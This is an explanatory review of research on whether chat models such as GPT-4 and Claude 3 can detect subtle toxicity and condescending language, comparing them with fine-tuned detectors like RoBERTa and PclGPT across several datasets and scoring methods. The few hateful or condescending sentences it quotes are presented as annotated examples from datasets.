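# Can general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 detect subtle toxicity?

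## What subtle toxicity is and how detection is scored

Toxicity detection is the automatic sorting of text into harmful and harmless. Websites use it to moderate comments, social scientists to measure hostility online, and AI developers to filter training text and check what their models write. Early tools mostly caught open abuse, such as slurs, threats and obscene insults. Subtle toxicity, or implicit toxicity, is harm that a text conveys through what it implies or takes for granted, without any open abuse. For example, an appeal for donations may be condescending toward the people who will receive the money, and asking someone where they are "really" from may imply that they don't belong.

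Since about 2023, general-purpose chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have offered a new way to sort toxic texts from harmless ones. They follow written instructions, so anyone can ask one whether a paragraph is condescending without first collecting training data. The older method is to train a smaller language model further on thousands of texts that people have labelled. Which method does better depends on what counts as subtle toxicity, who decided which texts contain it and, to a surprising degree, which score is used. Much of the detailed testing used models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models.

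### Hate, slights and condescension

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose Perspective API scores short texts for toxicity from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. "Only an idiot would write this" clearly fits. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, disputes the claim that toxicity makes people leave. It cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so toxic content evidently keeps some people reading even though it drives others away.

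Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. It attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or gender, and implicit hate speech does this in coded or indirect language. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) collects tweets from American hate groups and gives this example: "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." The sentence contains no insult, but it leaves the reader to infer that people who aren't white make a place worse. The paper sorts such messages into six types: white grievance, incitement to violence, claims of inferiority, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats. Annotators also wrote out the implied claim of each tweet as a short statement about its target. Indirect language lets writers deny that they meant the claim, and it gets past filters that look for keywords.

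A microaggression is a brief everyday slight to a member of a marginalized group, and the speaker may intend no offence. Sue, Capodilupo and colleagues (2007), in *Racial Microaggressions in Everyday Life*, gave the concept its standard definition and paired common remarks with the messages they send. Telling an Asian American "You speak good English" sends the message "You are not American", because the compliment only makes sense if the speaker had expected bad English. Sue and colleagues stress context, because a remark that seems harmless once can feel like an aggression to someone who hears it every week. This makes the category hard to define. Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild*, acknowledge the criticism that the concept is too vague, and they built a typology from people's own reports partly to answer it.

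Patronizing and condescending language (PCL) talks down to people or pities them, often out of a wish to help. The main English dataset, *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), is drawn from news stories about groups such as refugees, homeless people and poor families. One example is "They also have the right to love," which is meant warmly but implies that the right is the writer's to grant. Other patterns in the paper's typology include shallow solutions, such as spending a night in a sleeping bag to combat homelessness, and praise that presents poverty itself as admirable. Under the paper's definition, a harsh description of a harsh situation is not condescending merely because it saddens the reader. Openly hostile text is also excluded, because PCL expresses superiority through apparent kindness.

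In all the subtle cases, the reader has to infer the harmful part. In implicit hate speech, this is usually a claim that a group is dangerous, spoils things or gets more than its share. In condescension, it is a difference in standing, in which one side gives, knows and decides while the other receives. Microaggressions can imply either. Software that works mainly from the wording has little evidence of the harm, and it gives such text low scores. Breitfeller and colleagues (2019) published Perspective scores of 0.07 to 0.27 for seven typical microaggressions, including "For a female, you've got backbone." Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PclGPT*, found that condescending text also scored low, far below hate speech in both English and Chinese.

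### Two ways of detecting it

A fine-tuned detector begins as a general language model. The usual choice is RoBERTa, released in 2019. It is an encoder, which means that it turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector) and does not write anything itself. Its initial training consists of guessing hidden words in ordinary prose, and from this it picks up grammar, word meanings and a certain number of facts. Fine-tuning then works like this:

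1. A researcher adds a small output layer that converts the vector into a score for the label in question, say "condescending".
2. The training program feeds in a labelled paragraph and compares the model's score with the human label.
3. It adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the score moves towards the label.
4. It repeats this over the whole training set several times. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues made ten passes.

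After training, a boundary in the space of vectors separates most of the paragraphs that annotators called condescending from most of the others. A new paragraph gets the label of the side it falls on.

A chat model can be used to label text without changing its weights. A program assembles a prompt, sends it and processes the reply. The prompt template of Wang and colleagues tells the model to act as a linguist, defines PCL, supplies the text and asks for a label. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, used a simpler prompt with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, models from 2022 to 2024. It asked whether a sentence was hateful (or abusive, offensive, toxic or insulting, depending on the version) and required a YES or NO answer. This is zero-shot prompting, because the prompt contains no labelled examples. Their few-shot version added ten labelled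 examples, five abusive and five not, taken from annotation guidelines and the papers that introduced the datasets to avoid giving away answers from the test data.

The model replies in text, which researchers must convert into a label. Jaremko and colleagues wrote a script that stripped the punctuation and searched for YES or NO. In the rare cases where a model gave no clear answer, they used the label that model had given most often on the dataset. A published score therefore depends on the prompt and the script as well as the model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) describes zero-shot experiments on three hate speech datasets in which changing the definition in the prompt also changed the results, but inconsistently across models and datasets.

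A large chat model contains far more knowledge of the world than RoBERTa does. Knowing that people treat Neanderthals as a byword for stupidity helps in recognising the insult in "You are as smart as a Neanderthal", one of Jaremko and colleagues' test sentences. Recognising that a proposed remedy for poverty is shallow requires some knowledge of poverty. RoBERTa acquired some knowledge of this kind in its initial training, but a few thousand labelled paragraphs will not supply the rest.

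Fine-tuning gives a model the annotators' labelling conventions, which a prompt rarely contains. For *Don't Patronize Me!*, two annotators marked each paragraph 0 (no PCL), 1 (borderline) or 2 (clear PCL). A paragraph counts as negative if one annotator chose 0 and the other chose 1, but as positive if both chose 1. Hostile paragraphs also count as negative, however contemptuous they are. Nobody could derive these rules from a dictionary definition of condescension, but RoBERTa is trained on thousands of examples labelled according to them. Similarly, Perspective API's published definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition is enough under the instructions to annotators. A chat model that applied the published definition exactly would be stricter than the people who produced the labels, and every resulting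 difference would be scored as the model's error.

Some of a chat model's errors come from missing condescension and others from using a different standard from the labels, and a single score combines the two. Few-shot examples can convey part of the labelling convention, but ten sentences cannot cover many borderline cases. Fine-tuning teaches the model too much, including associations that merely happen to hold in its training set. For example, the 2020 RoBERTa model wrongly flagged a passage about "excruciating pressure" on the British health service as condescending. Such emotional wording is common in pitying descriptions of the poor, but this writer was attacking government underfunding.

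### Where the correct answers come from

Both methods need an answer key. Researchers usually have several people label each text and treat the most common answer, the majority label, as correct. For *Latent Hatred*, three crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. At least two of them agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. With majority labels, a tweet that split the workers two to one counts as much in the final score as one they all agreed on.

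Researchers report how far annotators agree, and raw percentages flatter them when one label is rare. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The two main annotators of *Don't Patronize Me!* gave the same label to 9,182 of about 10,640 paragraphs, or 86%, which sounds excellent. Their kappa was 0.41. Most of the paragraphs contain no condescension, so two people who handed out labels at random, each in their usual proportions, would still agree most of the time. Working back from the published figures, chance agreement comes to about 77%, and the annotators covered roughly two fifths of the distance from there to 100%. When Pérez-Almendros and colleagues left out every paragraph that either annotator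 had called borderline, kappa rose to 0.61.

Figures of this size are normal for subtle toxicity. Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more annotators, was 0.46 for the types of microaggression in Breitfeller and colleagues' data. ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants over seven pilot rounds to assign tweets to six types of implicit hate. Their kappa was 0.61, then 0.55 in a later check. When a model occasionally disagrees with labels like these, it may be wrong, or its answer may match that of an annotator who was outvoted.

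### Precision, recall and the F1 scores

Suppose 100 of 1,000 paragraphs are condescending according to the majority label. A model flags 300 paragraphs, including 70 of those 100.

| | Condescending | Not condescending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged paragraphs that really are condescending: 70 of 300, or 23%. Recall is the share of condescending paragraphs that the model flags: 70 of 100, or 70%. Either one alone is easy to inflate. A model that flags everything has perfect recall, and a model that flags only the single most blatant paragraph probably has perfect precision. The F1 score therefore combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

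$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here it comes to 0.35.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 740 of 1,000, or 74%. A model that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy, 90%, because it would be right about all 900 ordinary paragraphs. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, explains that accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction on one dataset, and so depends strictly on how common each class is in that dataset.

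Many papers instead use macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. For the ordinary paragraphs, the first model's precision is 670 of 700 and its recall is 670 of 900, which gives an F1 of 0.84. Averaging this with its F1 of 0.35 for the toxic paragraphs gives a macro-F1 of 0.59. The idle model's two F1 scores are 0 and 0.95, so its macro-F1 is 0.47. On data like these, a model that detects nothing scores about 0.47, so the useful part of the scale starts there rather than at zero.

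Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that "macro F1" refers to two different formulas. The common one averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages the precisions and the recalls separately, then combines the two averages. On the example it gives 0.65 instead of 0.59, and in extreme cases the results differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula because the second gives higher scores to models that make mostly one kind of error.

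Scores also depend on the make-up of the test set. If the same model is tested on 500 condescending and 500 ordinary paragraphs, with the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, it flags 350 paragraphs correctly and about 128 wrongly. Its precision rises from 23% to 73%, and its F1 on the condescending class rises from 0.35 to 0.72.

These problems arose in a 2022 public competition on detecting condescension, which tested dozens of fine-tuned systems. Its organisers, Perez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 4*, ranked entries by F1 on the condescending class only. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2022), in *ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4*, fine-tuned T5, another pre-trained language model, and report that one version scored 0.74 on their own development data and 0.54 on the competition's test set. These scores measure different things. The 0.74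 is a macro-F1, the average of 0.95 on ordinary paragraphs and 0.53 on condescending ones, while the 0.54 is F1 on condescending paragraphs alone. The model therefore detected condescension about equally well on both datasets. The paper describes all of its F1 scores as macro scores, so a reader has to check the competition's rules to discover the difference.

RoBERTa's scores on material from *Don't Patronize Me!* vary even more. The 2020 dataset paper reports 70.6 out of 100, the 2022 competition paper reports 49.1, and *PclGPT* reports 77.4 in 2024. The first two are F1 scores for the condescending class. But random guessing had a precision of 24.8% in the 2020 experiment, which implies that about a quarter of the evaluation paragraphs were condescending, compared with about 9.5% of the whole dataset. The 2024 figure is a macro average. Differences in training runs and test paragraphs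 also explain some of the spread. A chat model that scored 60 could therefore appear better or worse than RoBERTa, depending on which paper's score it was compared with. Scores are comparable only if they use the same formula, class and test texts.

### What "reliably" can mean

An F1 score alone can't show whether a model is reliable, because reliability can mean missing few condescending paragraphs (high recall) or raising few false alarms (high precision). Changing the threshold or making the prompt stricter or looser usually raises one and lowers the other, and the right balance depends on the use. A charity that screens its own press releases can use the model in the example, since a person will review the 300 flagged paragraphs and dismiss most of the flags. A platform that automatically deleted the same 300 would remove 230 harmless posts. F1 on the condescending class weights precision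 and recall equally, which may suit neither the charity nor the platform.

A reliable detector should also give the same text the same verdict tomorrow, or after a harmless rewording of the question. Jaremko and colleagues ran each combination of model, prompt and dataset once, as many studies do, and a single run cannot show how much the answers vary. Updates can also change the answers. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stops after December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Researchers who use a commercial chat model face the same risks, because its provider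 can change or withdraw it.

Finally, a detector should be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the texts to which it gives a 70% chance of being toxic, about 70% should be toxic. Perspective's scores look like such probabilities, but Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, and few real comment sections have that balance. A chat model that has to answer YES or NO gives no confidence at all. If annotators split two to one on a sentence, neither the model's YES nor the majority label shows the split.

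## Benchmarks of patronizing and condescending language

The fullest comparison of chat models with trained detectors of condescension is *PclGPT* (2024), in which Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 (2024) against RoBERTa and their own detector, also called PclGPT. The chat models did much worse than the detectors. On *Don't Patronize Me!*, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 54.3 out of 100, compared with 77.4 for RoBERTa and 81.1 for PclGPT. All three chat models are now old. Part of the gap also comes from how people labelled the data, and one of the datasets probably contains a clue that reveals many of the correct labels.

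### Three datasets

To build *Don't Patronize Me!*, Pérez-Almendros and colleagues searched a corpus of online news from 2010 to 2018 for ten keywords, including "homeless", "refugee", "women" and "in need". They took similar numbers of paragraphs from each of 20 English-speaking countries. The version that most researchers use has 10,469 paragraphs, of which 993 count as condescending. Two annotators read every paragraph. In 590 cases, a large number relative to the 993 positive examples, one annotator saw clear condescension where the other saw none, and a third decided.

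The annotators then marked the condescending passages and sorted them into seven categories. The most common is "unbalanced power relations", in which the writer offers help or grants rights from a position of power ("They deserve another opportunity"). The second most common is "compassion", which is flowery pity. The others are shallow solutions, presuppositions (including stereotypes), an authority voice that advises people on their own lives, softening metaphors, and "the poorer, the merrier", which admires people for being poor or disabled.

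*TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019) instead covers condescension between two people in an argument. Wang and Potts found examples on Reddit by looking for people who complained about it. They started with 2.62 million pairs of comments and replies in which the reply used a word related to condescension. They kept about 66,000 in which the reply also quoted the comment, so that the complaint was about particular words. Crowdworkers labelled 4,992 of these pairs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.59, and judged 3,255 of the quoted passages condescending. Wang and Potts weighted each worker's answers by an estimate of that worker's reliability rather than taking the majority label. They then added random pairs with no condescension-related words to make a balanced version of the dataset and another with 20 ordinary pairs for every condescending one.

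Wang and Potts wanted to show that condescension depends on context. A remark that is friendly between friends can be condescending from a customer to a shop assistant. They fine-tuned BERT, the 2018 model on which RoBERTa is based. On the uneven version, it scored a macro-F1 of 65.0 with only the quoted words as input and 68.4 when the input also included the text before them in the comment. Neither input included the reply. When they ran the model on whole Reddit communities, it rated one called "funny" as especially condescending, and they suspect that it misclassified irony as condescension.

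Wang and colleagues built the third dataset, CPCL, for the PclGPT study. It has 18,253 Chinese texts from the microblogging site Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, about a quarter of them condescending. Two annotators labelled the texts and two others checked them. All four were aged about 20 to 30 and had postgraduate degrees. They used a web form to record whether a text was condescending, which of five categories it belonged to, and whether the condescension was weak, moderate or strong. The instructions on the form were to exclude texts with clear insults, which the English dataset also excludes. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.62, or 0.67 without the texts whose condescension any annotator had rated weak.

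### The 2022 competition

The best-known results on *Don't Patronize Me!* come from SemEval-2022 Task 4, a competition that attracted 77 teams. Perez-Almendros and colleagues collected 3,898 new paragraphs for the test set and left out the borderline ones, which made it somewhat easier than the training data. The winning entry had an F1 score of 65.1 on the condescending class, compared with 15.5 for random guessing. Its precision was 64.6 and its recall 65.6, so it missed about a third of the condescending paragraphs, and about a third of the paragraphs it flagged were not condescending.

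*PALI-NLP at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning system, in which three copies of the large version of RoBERTa voted on each paragraph. The team trained each copy on extra condescending examples and adjusted its upper layers faster than its lower ones. Each input also included the search keyword and the country of the news outlet. These refinements added little. The same RoBERTa model scored 62.6 without the special training methods or the voting, while the organisers' own RoBERTa baseline scored only 49.1. Ordinary choices about model size and training settings therefore seem to matter more than the winning team's refinements, and any claim that a new method beats RoBERTa depends heavily on how well the baseline was trained.

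The team BEIKE NLP submitted an entry that resembled chat prompting. It rewrote the task as a sentence with a blank to fill, roughly "[paragraph] is (not) condescending", and fine-tuned an encoder to fill it. The entry came fourth with a score of 64.1, so putting the task into words did not hurt the performance of a model that had also learned from the labelled paragraphs.

Systems in the competition also had to name the category of condescension, which proved much harder. Hu and colleagues' entry had an F1 of 62.8 for unbalanced power relations and 8.7 for "the poorer, the merrier". Words such as "us", "they" and "help" often indicate the first category, while the second has few examples and no such vocabulary.

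### How Wang and colleagues trained PclGPT

PclGPT is a pair of models. The English one began as LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, and the Chinese one as ChatGLM-3-6B, which has six billion. Both are small for 2024 chat models but far larger than RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues trained them in two stages.

In the first stage, further pre-training, the model practised predicting the next word in relevant text. For English, the researchers started with 1.48 million sentences from Reddit communities known for offensive content. Most of the abuse there is overt, so they had a language model list more than 500 condescending terms, which three people cut to 379. They kept every sentence that contained a listed term and 30% of the rest, leaving about 1.09 million. For Chinese, they collected about 315,000 Weibo posts that mentioned disadvantaged groups.

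The second stage was instruction tuning on labelled examples from *Don't Patronize Me!*, TalkDown and CPCL. Each example consisted of a text in the researchers' prompt template, with its linguist role and definition, and the correct label. The template could also list the subcategories and state whether the text's toxicity was mild, moderate or severe, a rating that Wang and colleagues took from Perspective API. The tuning adjusted all the model's weights over five passes through the data.

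The encoders were also trained on the labelled examples. The chat models got the same instruction format but no training and no examples in the prompt. The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. CCPC is an earlier Chinese dataset that none of the systems were trained on.

| Model | *Don't Patronize Me!* | TalkDown | CPCL | CCPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 46.9 | 56.7 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
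| GPT-4, zero-shot | 54.3 | 60.5 | 55.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3, zero-shot | 52.3 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, zero-shot | 51.4 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 86.5 | 61.3 | 55.4 |
| Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 71.8 | 87.4 | 66.6 | 56.0 |
| Chinese-BERT, fine-tuned | 66.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.1 |
| PclGPT | 81.1 | 88.9 | 70.2 | 60.2 |

The English PclGPT scored 81.1 on *Don't Patronize Me!*, while the LLaMA model it was trained from, which is the same size, scored 51.4. RoBERTa reached 77.4 with a small fraction of the parameters. GPT-4, a far more capable model than either, scored in the fifties. Training on the task therefore mattered much more than size. The study didn't test a version of LLaMA with instruction tuning alone, so it doesn't show how much the million Reddit sentences contributed. Since RoBERTa did nearly as well from the labelled paragraphs alone,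 most of the improvement probably came from the labels. Including toxicity ratings in the prompt raised scores by about one point on three of the datasets and three points on CCPC.

PclGPT's score of 81.1 can't be compared directly with the 65.1 that won the 2022 competition, because the two were calculated with different formulas. If about 8% to 10% of the test paragraphs were condescending, PclGPT's averaged precision and recall imply an F1 of about 65 on the condescending class, which matches the winner's score. The same calculation gives about 59 for Wang and colleagues' RoBERTa, below the 62.6 that Hu and colleagues got from a larger version. On this dataset, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a million extra sentences seems to have done about as well as three well-trained copies of a 2019 encoder.

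### How close GPT-4 was to chance

GPT-4's macro recall on *Don't Patronize Me!* was 57.5%. That sounds as if it found more than half of the condescending paragraphs, but macro recall is the average of two rates: the share of condescending paragraphs that the model flags and the share of ordinary paragraphs that it leaves alone. Suppose a program ignores the text and flags each paragraph with probability $p$. It catches a share $p$ of the condescending paragraphs and correctly leaves alone a share $1-p$ of the ordinary ones, so its macro recall is

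$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Chance is therefore 50%, and GPT-4 was 7.5 points above it.

Doubling that distance gives the difference between the two flagging rates. GPT-4 flagged condescending paragraphs 15 percentage points more often than ordinary ones, as it would if it flagged, say, 40% of the first and 25% of the second. The difference was about 57 points for RoBERTa and 64 for PclGPT, but only about 5 for ChatGPT, Claude 3 and the untrained LLaMA model. On this dataset, then, Claude 3 could hardly tell condescending paragraphs from ordinary ones by the annotators' standard.

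Macro recall doesn't distinguish a model that misses condescension from one that flags it too often. A rough calculation from ChatGPT's three published figures suggests that it did both. If about 8% of the test paragraphs were condescending, ChatGPT flagged around a third of all paragraphs, and it flagged condescending ones only slightly more often than the rest. It therefore missed most of the condescending paragraphs and raised many false alarms. The same calculation doesn't work for GPT-4, because its averaged precision of 51.5 is slightly too low to be consistent with its recall on such a test set. At least one of those two figures is probably slightly wrong.

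The F1 scores of the two OpenAI models may not be strictly comparable either. GPT-4's 54.3 exactly matches the macro-F1 formula that gives higher scores, which averages precision and recall before computing F1. That formula would have given ChatGPT 51.5 instead of 46.9, so the improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 may have been about three points instead of seven. Neither correction brings GPT-4 close to RoBERTa's score.

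### Which groups and categories were hard

Wang and colleagues broke down the results on *Don't Patronize Me!* by the group each paragraph described, but only for PclGPT and the fine-tuned BERT models. All of these models did best on paragraphs about poor families and homeless people and worst on those about migrants and immigrants. Their explanation is that readers more readily see pity for the poor as condescending, while attitudes to migrants are more ambiguous.

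A simpler explanation is that the models had fewer examples to learn from. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues' annotators marked 600 condescending passages in paragraphs about homeless people and 557 in those about poor families, but only 126 for "migrant" and 102 for "immigrant", though the number of paragraphs was similar for each keyword. This shortage would be a problem for fine-tuned models in particular. A chat model used without fine-tuning doesn't depend on these examples, but nobody in the study checked whether GPT-4's errors followed the same pattern.

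Disagreement between annotators can't fully explain the models' errors, because some kinds of condescension are easy for people to recognize but hard for trained detectors. On the Chinese data, PclGPT scored 72.1 on "spectator" texts, in which the writer comments on other people's troubles from a safe distance, but only 57.4 on "compassion", the category on which annotators agreed most (kappa 0.71). The English data shows the same mismatch. Annotators agreed most often on "the poorer, the merrier", but RoBERTa did worst on it, with an F1 of 20.5 in the 2020 experiments, though it had only 64 marked passages to learn from.

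Training raised scores most on "appeal", in which the writer calls on others to help a disadvantaged group. ChatGLM scored 24.5 there without training, and PclGPT, which is the same model after training, scored 65.0. Annotators agreed least on this category, with a kappa of 0.48. Since trained annotators often disagree about where an appeal becomes condescending, a model can hardly work it out from general knowledge, but with thousands of examples it can learn where these particular annotators tended to draw the line.

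Some of the difficulty also comes from the lack of hostile words. Wang and colleagues plotted Perspective's toxicity scores for each test set. Texts in *Don't Patronize Me!* and CCPC cluster near zero, while those in TalkDown spread over the whole scale, as one would expect of Reddit arguments. Most models also did better on TalkDown, which Wang and colleagues link to more openly toxic text being easier to detect. That is plausible, but another feature of TalkDown could explain the models' better results.

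### A clue in TalkDown

When Wang and colleagues prepared TalkDown for training, they joined each comment to its reply. Wang and Potts had found the dataset's condescending examples by looking for replies that complained of condescension, and had chosen the ordinary examples at random from pairs that didn't mention it. If the test texts also included the replies, a model could have inferred many of the labels from whether the reply complained of condescension.

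In the balanced version of TalkDown, 1,737 of the 3,255 ordinary pairs come from the cases crowdworkers rejected, so their replies contain a condescension-related word, while the replies in the other 1,518 don't. A program that flagged every pair with such a word in the reply would find all the condescending examples and wrongly flag the 1,737. By a rough calculation, its macro-F1 would be about 71, higher than GPT-4's or Claude 3's, even though it ignored the comment.

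Fine-tuned models can learn this shortcut from their training examples, then improve on it by learning how genuine complaints are usually worded. A chat model asked whether "a given text" is condescending has no reason to treat an accusation as proof. The scores fit this explanation. BERT, which wasn't given the replies, reached at most 70.8 on the balanced version in 2019, while multilingual BERT, which is not a stronger model, reached 87.4 in the PclGPT study. The test data may also overlap with the training data. Wang and colleagues count 74,865 pairs, exactly the sum of TalkDown's two versions, and both versions contain the same condescending examples, so some could appear in both training and test data unless the researchers removed the duplicates.

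GPT-4's score of 60.5 on TalkDown is still poor, but the 26-point gap between GPT-4 and RoBERTa is weak evidence about which model recognizes condescension better.

### Whether the comparison is fair

*Don't Patronize Me!* has no such clue, and the gap there is almost as large, at 23 points. However, the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators, while GPT-4 was given only a definition. Wang and colleagues justify zero-shot prompting by saying that chat models do little better on this task with a few examples, but they give no few-shot scores. They also don't say which version of GPT-4 or which of the three Claude 3 models they used.

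Their fourth test set, CCPC, is a partial check on how much the fine-tuned models gained from training on labels from the dataset they were tested on. The same research group had published CCPC in 2023 with the same five categories, but none of the models trained on it. The Chinese systems trained on CPCL instead. Chinese-BERT fell from 67.3 on CPCL to 57.1 on CCPC, and PclGPT fell from 70.2 to 60.2. GPT-4 and Claude 3 scored about the same on both. Claude 3 scored 57.6 on CCPC, higher than every fine-tuned encoder, and only PclGPT beat it, by 2.6 points.

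Most of the fine-tuned encoders' advantage in Chinese therefore disappeared on a new set of labels, even one based on similar guidelines. CCPC might be harder, but then the chat models should also have done worse on it. Their scores had little room to fall, though, because they had started only a little above chance. The result suggests that the encoders learned a good deal about one dataset from fine-tuning and less about condescension in general, but it doesn't suggest that the chat models were good at the task.

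The original comparison is a fair test of whether GPT-4 could replace a trained detector on a particular dataset. In 2024, an organisation with 10,000 labelled paragraphs would have done better to train a detector on them than to prompt GPT-4. An organisation with no labels of its own would have had to choose between a chat model and a detector trained on someone else's labels, and the CCPC results suggest that neither was clearly better.

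### The dispute over the labels

GPT-4 missed all four examples that the PclGPT paper discusses in detail, and Claude 3 missed one. Wang and colleagues picked texts that annotators had called condescending, so the examples can show only misses. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study false alarms. The examples are still worth reading because GPT-4 was not clearly wrong in some of them.

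The easiest example is a Chinese sentence saying that children from single-parent families are mostly hard to get along with. This is a plain stereotype. Claude 3 and Chinese-BERT caught it, but GPT-4 missed it for no obvious reason.

In another example, someone asks what else "these so-called 'poor' families think they deserve" after they have already received relief money. The contempt is obvious, but Pérez-Almendros and colleagues' definition excludes open hostility, and the sentence shows no apparent kindness. A model that applied this definition literally could answer "no" even if it interpreted the sentence correctly.

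The third says that for some male prostitutes, the "clients" they picked up on a certain corner were their only means of survival. According to the paper, the writer takes a superior position and invites pity. The sentence could equally be a factual statement from a report on homelessness. Claude 3 agreed with the annotators, while GPT-4 and RoBERTa didn't.

The last is an appeal on behalf of migrant workers, which says that their money is hard-earned and they should be paid on time. The annotators labelled it as condescending under "appeal" and "compassion". The paper argues that the appeal is superficial and reduces the workers' struggle to a matter of wages. But unpaid wages are a real grievance, and a trade union could publish the same sentence. GPT-4, Claude 3, RoBERTa and Chinese-BERT all classified it as harmless. Only PclGPT and the untrained ChatGLM matched the annotators' label,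 and ChatGLM scored 24.5 on appeals in general, so its match looks like luck.

*Don't Patronize Me!* has similar cases. One positive example is the headline "After Vatican controversy, McDonald's helps feed homeless in Rome." Another reports a call for people to donate blood to save the lives of patients who need transfusions. The annotators marked it for unbalanced power relations and authority voice. Donated blood does save lives, so the usual objection that the charity is a shallow solution hardly applies. A third quotes someone who explains that asylum seekers aren't allowed to work, that their children are stateless, and that this causes stress in the community. RoBERTa classified it as harmless, which counted as an error because the example was labeled condescending. Yet the speaker blames a policy, and Pérez-Almendros and colleagues list hiding who is responsible as one mark of condescension.

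A label that surprises most people may still be right. Condescension is usually unconscious and well meant, so a reader who sees nothing wrong with a sentence may share the writer's blind spot, and a condescension detector is meant to catch what most people overlook. The annotators also had training and a detailed typology, which casual readers do not. Half of CPCL's annotators were women, one of the groups the dataset covers, but neither paper reports whether any annotator was disabled or had been poor or homeless. A homeless person might object to some of these texts more or less than a media graduate does.

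Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) also point out, in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, that *Don't Patronize Me!* inconsistently labels news stories that only report someone else's condescending words. One paragraph labelled as condescending quotes a businessman's challenge to families who can spare something: "why not adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty?" Two annotators who agree that the quoted words are condescending can still label the paragraph differently if one judges the speaker and the other judges the newspaper.

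These examples can't show how many of the labels are doubtful, since researchers chose them for discussion. They do show that some of the answers counted against GPT-4 were defensible, while others, such as the one on the remark about single-parent families, were real failures. Wang and colleagues also found that GPT-4's score fell when they added ambiguous texts to a test set, as one would expect if many of its errors were on texts with disputable labels. Such texts are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. RoBERTa and PclGPT could learn the annotators' habits only because those habits were fairly regular, and a 15-point difference between GPT-4's two flagging rates is consistent with many plain mistakes.

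### Results since 2024

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no scores for GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 or later, or Gemini on *Don't Patronize Me!*, TalkDown or CPCL. The recent studies of condescension they found use purpose-built or fine-tuned models.

In October 2026, Xiang and colleagues published results for a BERT model fine-tuned on *Don't Patronize Me!*. It reached an F1 of 52.8 on the condescending class, well below the competition's winning score of 65.1. They tested it on 1,046 held-out paragraphs that, unlike the competition's test set, included borderline cases. They did not test any chat models. They also describe a plan to test Mandarin on CCPC but report no Mandarin results.

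Xiang and colleagues' most useful finding is that artificial training data made their model worse. To make up for the shortage of condescending paragraphs, they created variants of the real ones by deleting a word or replacing one with a synonym. Adding three variants of each paragraph lowered F1 to 43.3 with deletion and 41.7 with synonyms. With nine deletion variants per paragraph, the model flagged almost every paragraph, condescending or not. They suspect that changing a single word can remove the condescension while keeping the meaning, so the model was trained on wrongly labelled examples.

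The model's errors were much like those of RoBERTa six years earlier. It wrongly flagged a factual sentence about a "crippling" drought that had left millions in need of food aid, and missed a condescending one that described homeless children as "living like refugees in their own country". Both sentences use emotional language about suffering, but for different purposes. The paper also warns that a detector could disadvantage writers from poor or marginalized communities who describe their own lives, because it classifies text without information about who wrote it.

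Research on condescending language in Chinese has moved to video. In *CPCLDetector*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) added 103,000 viewer comments to a dataset of videos about vulnerable groups, on the grounds that detectors miss some condescending videos without them. Their purpose-built model beat the previous best on the original dataset. As in TalkDown, responses are used as evidence about the original. The comments would help a moderator who reviews a video after viewers have responded, but not one who must decide before publication.

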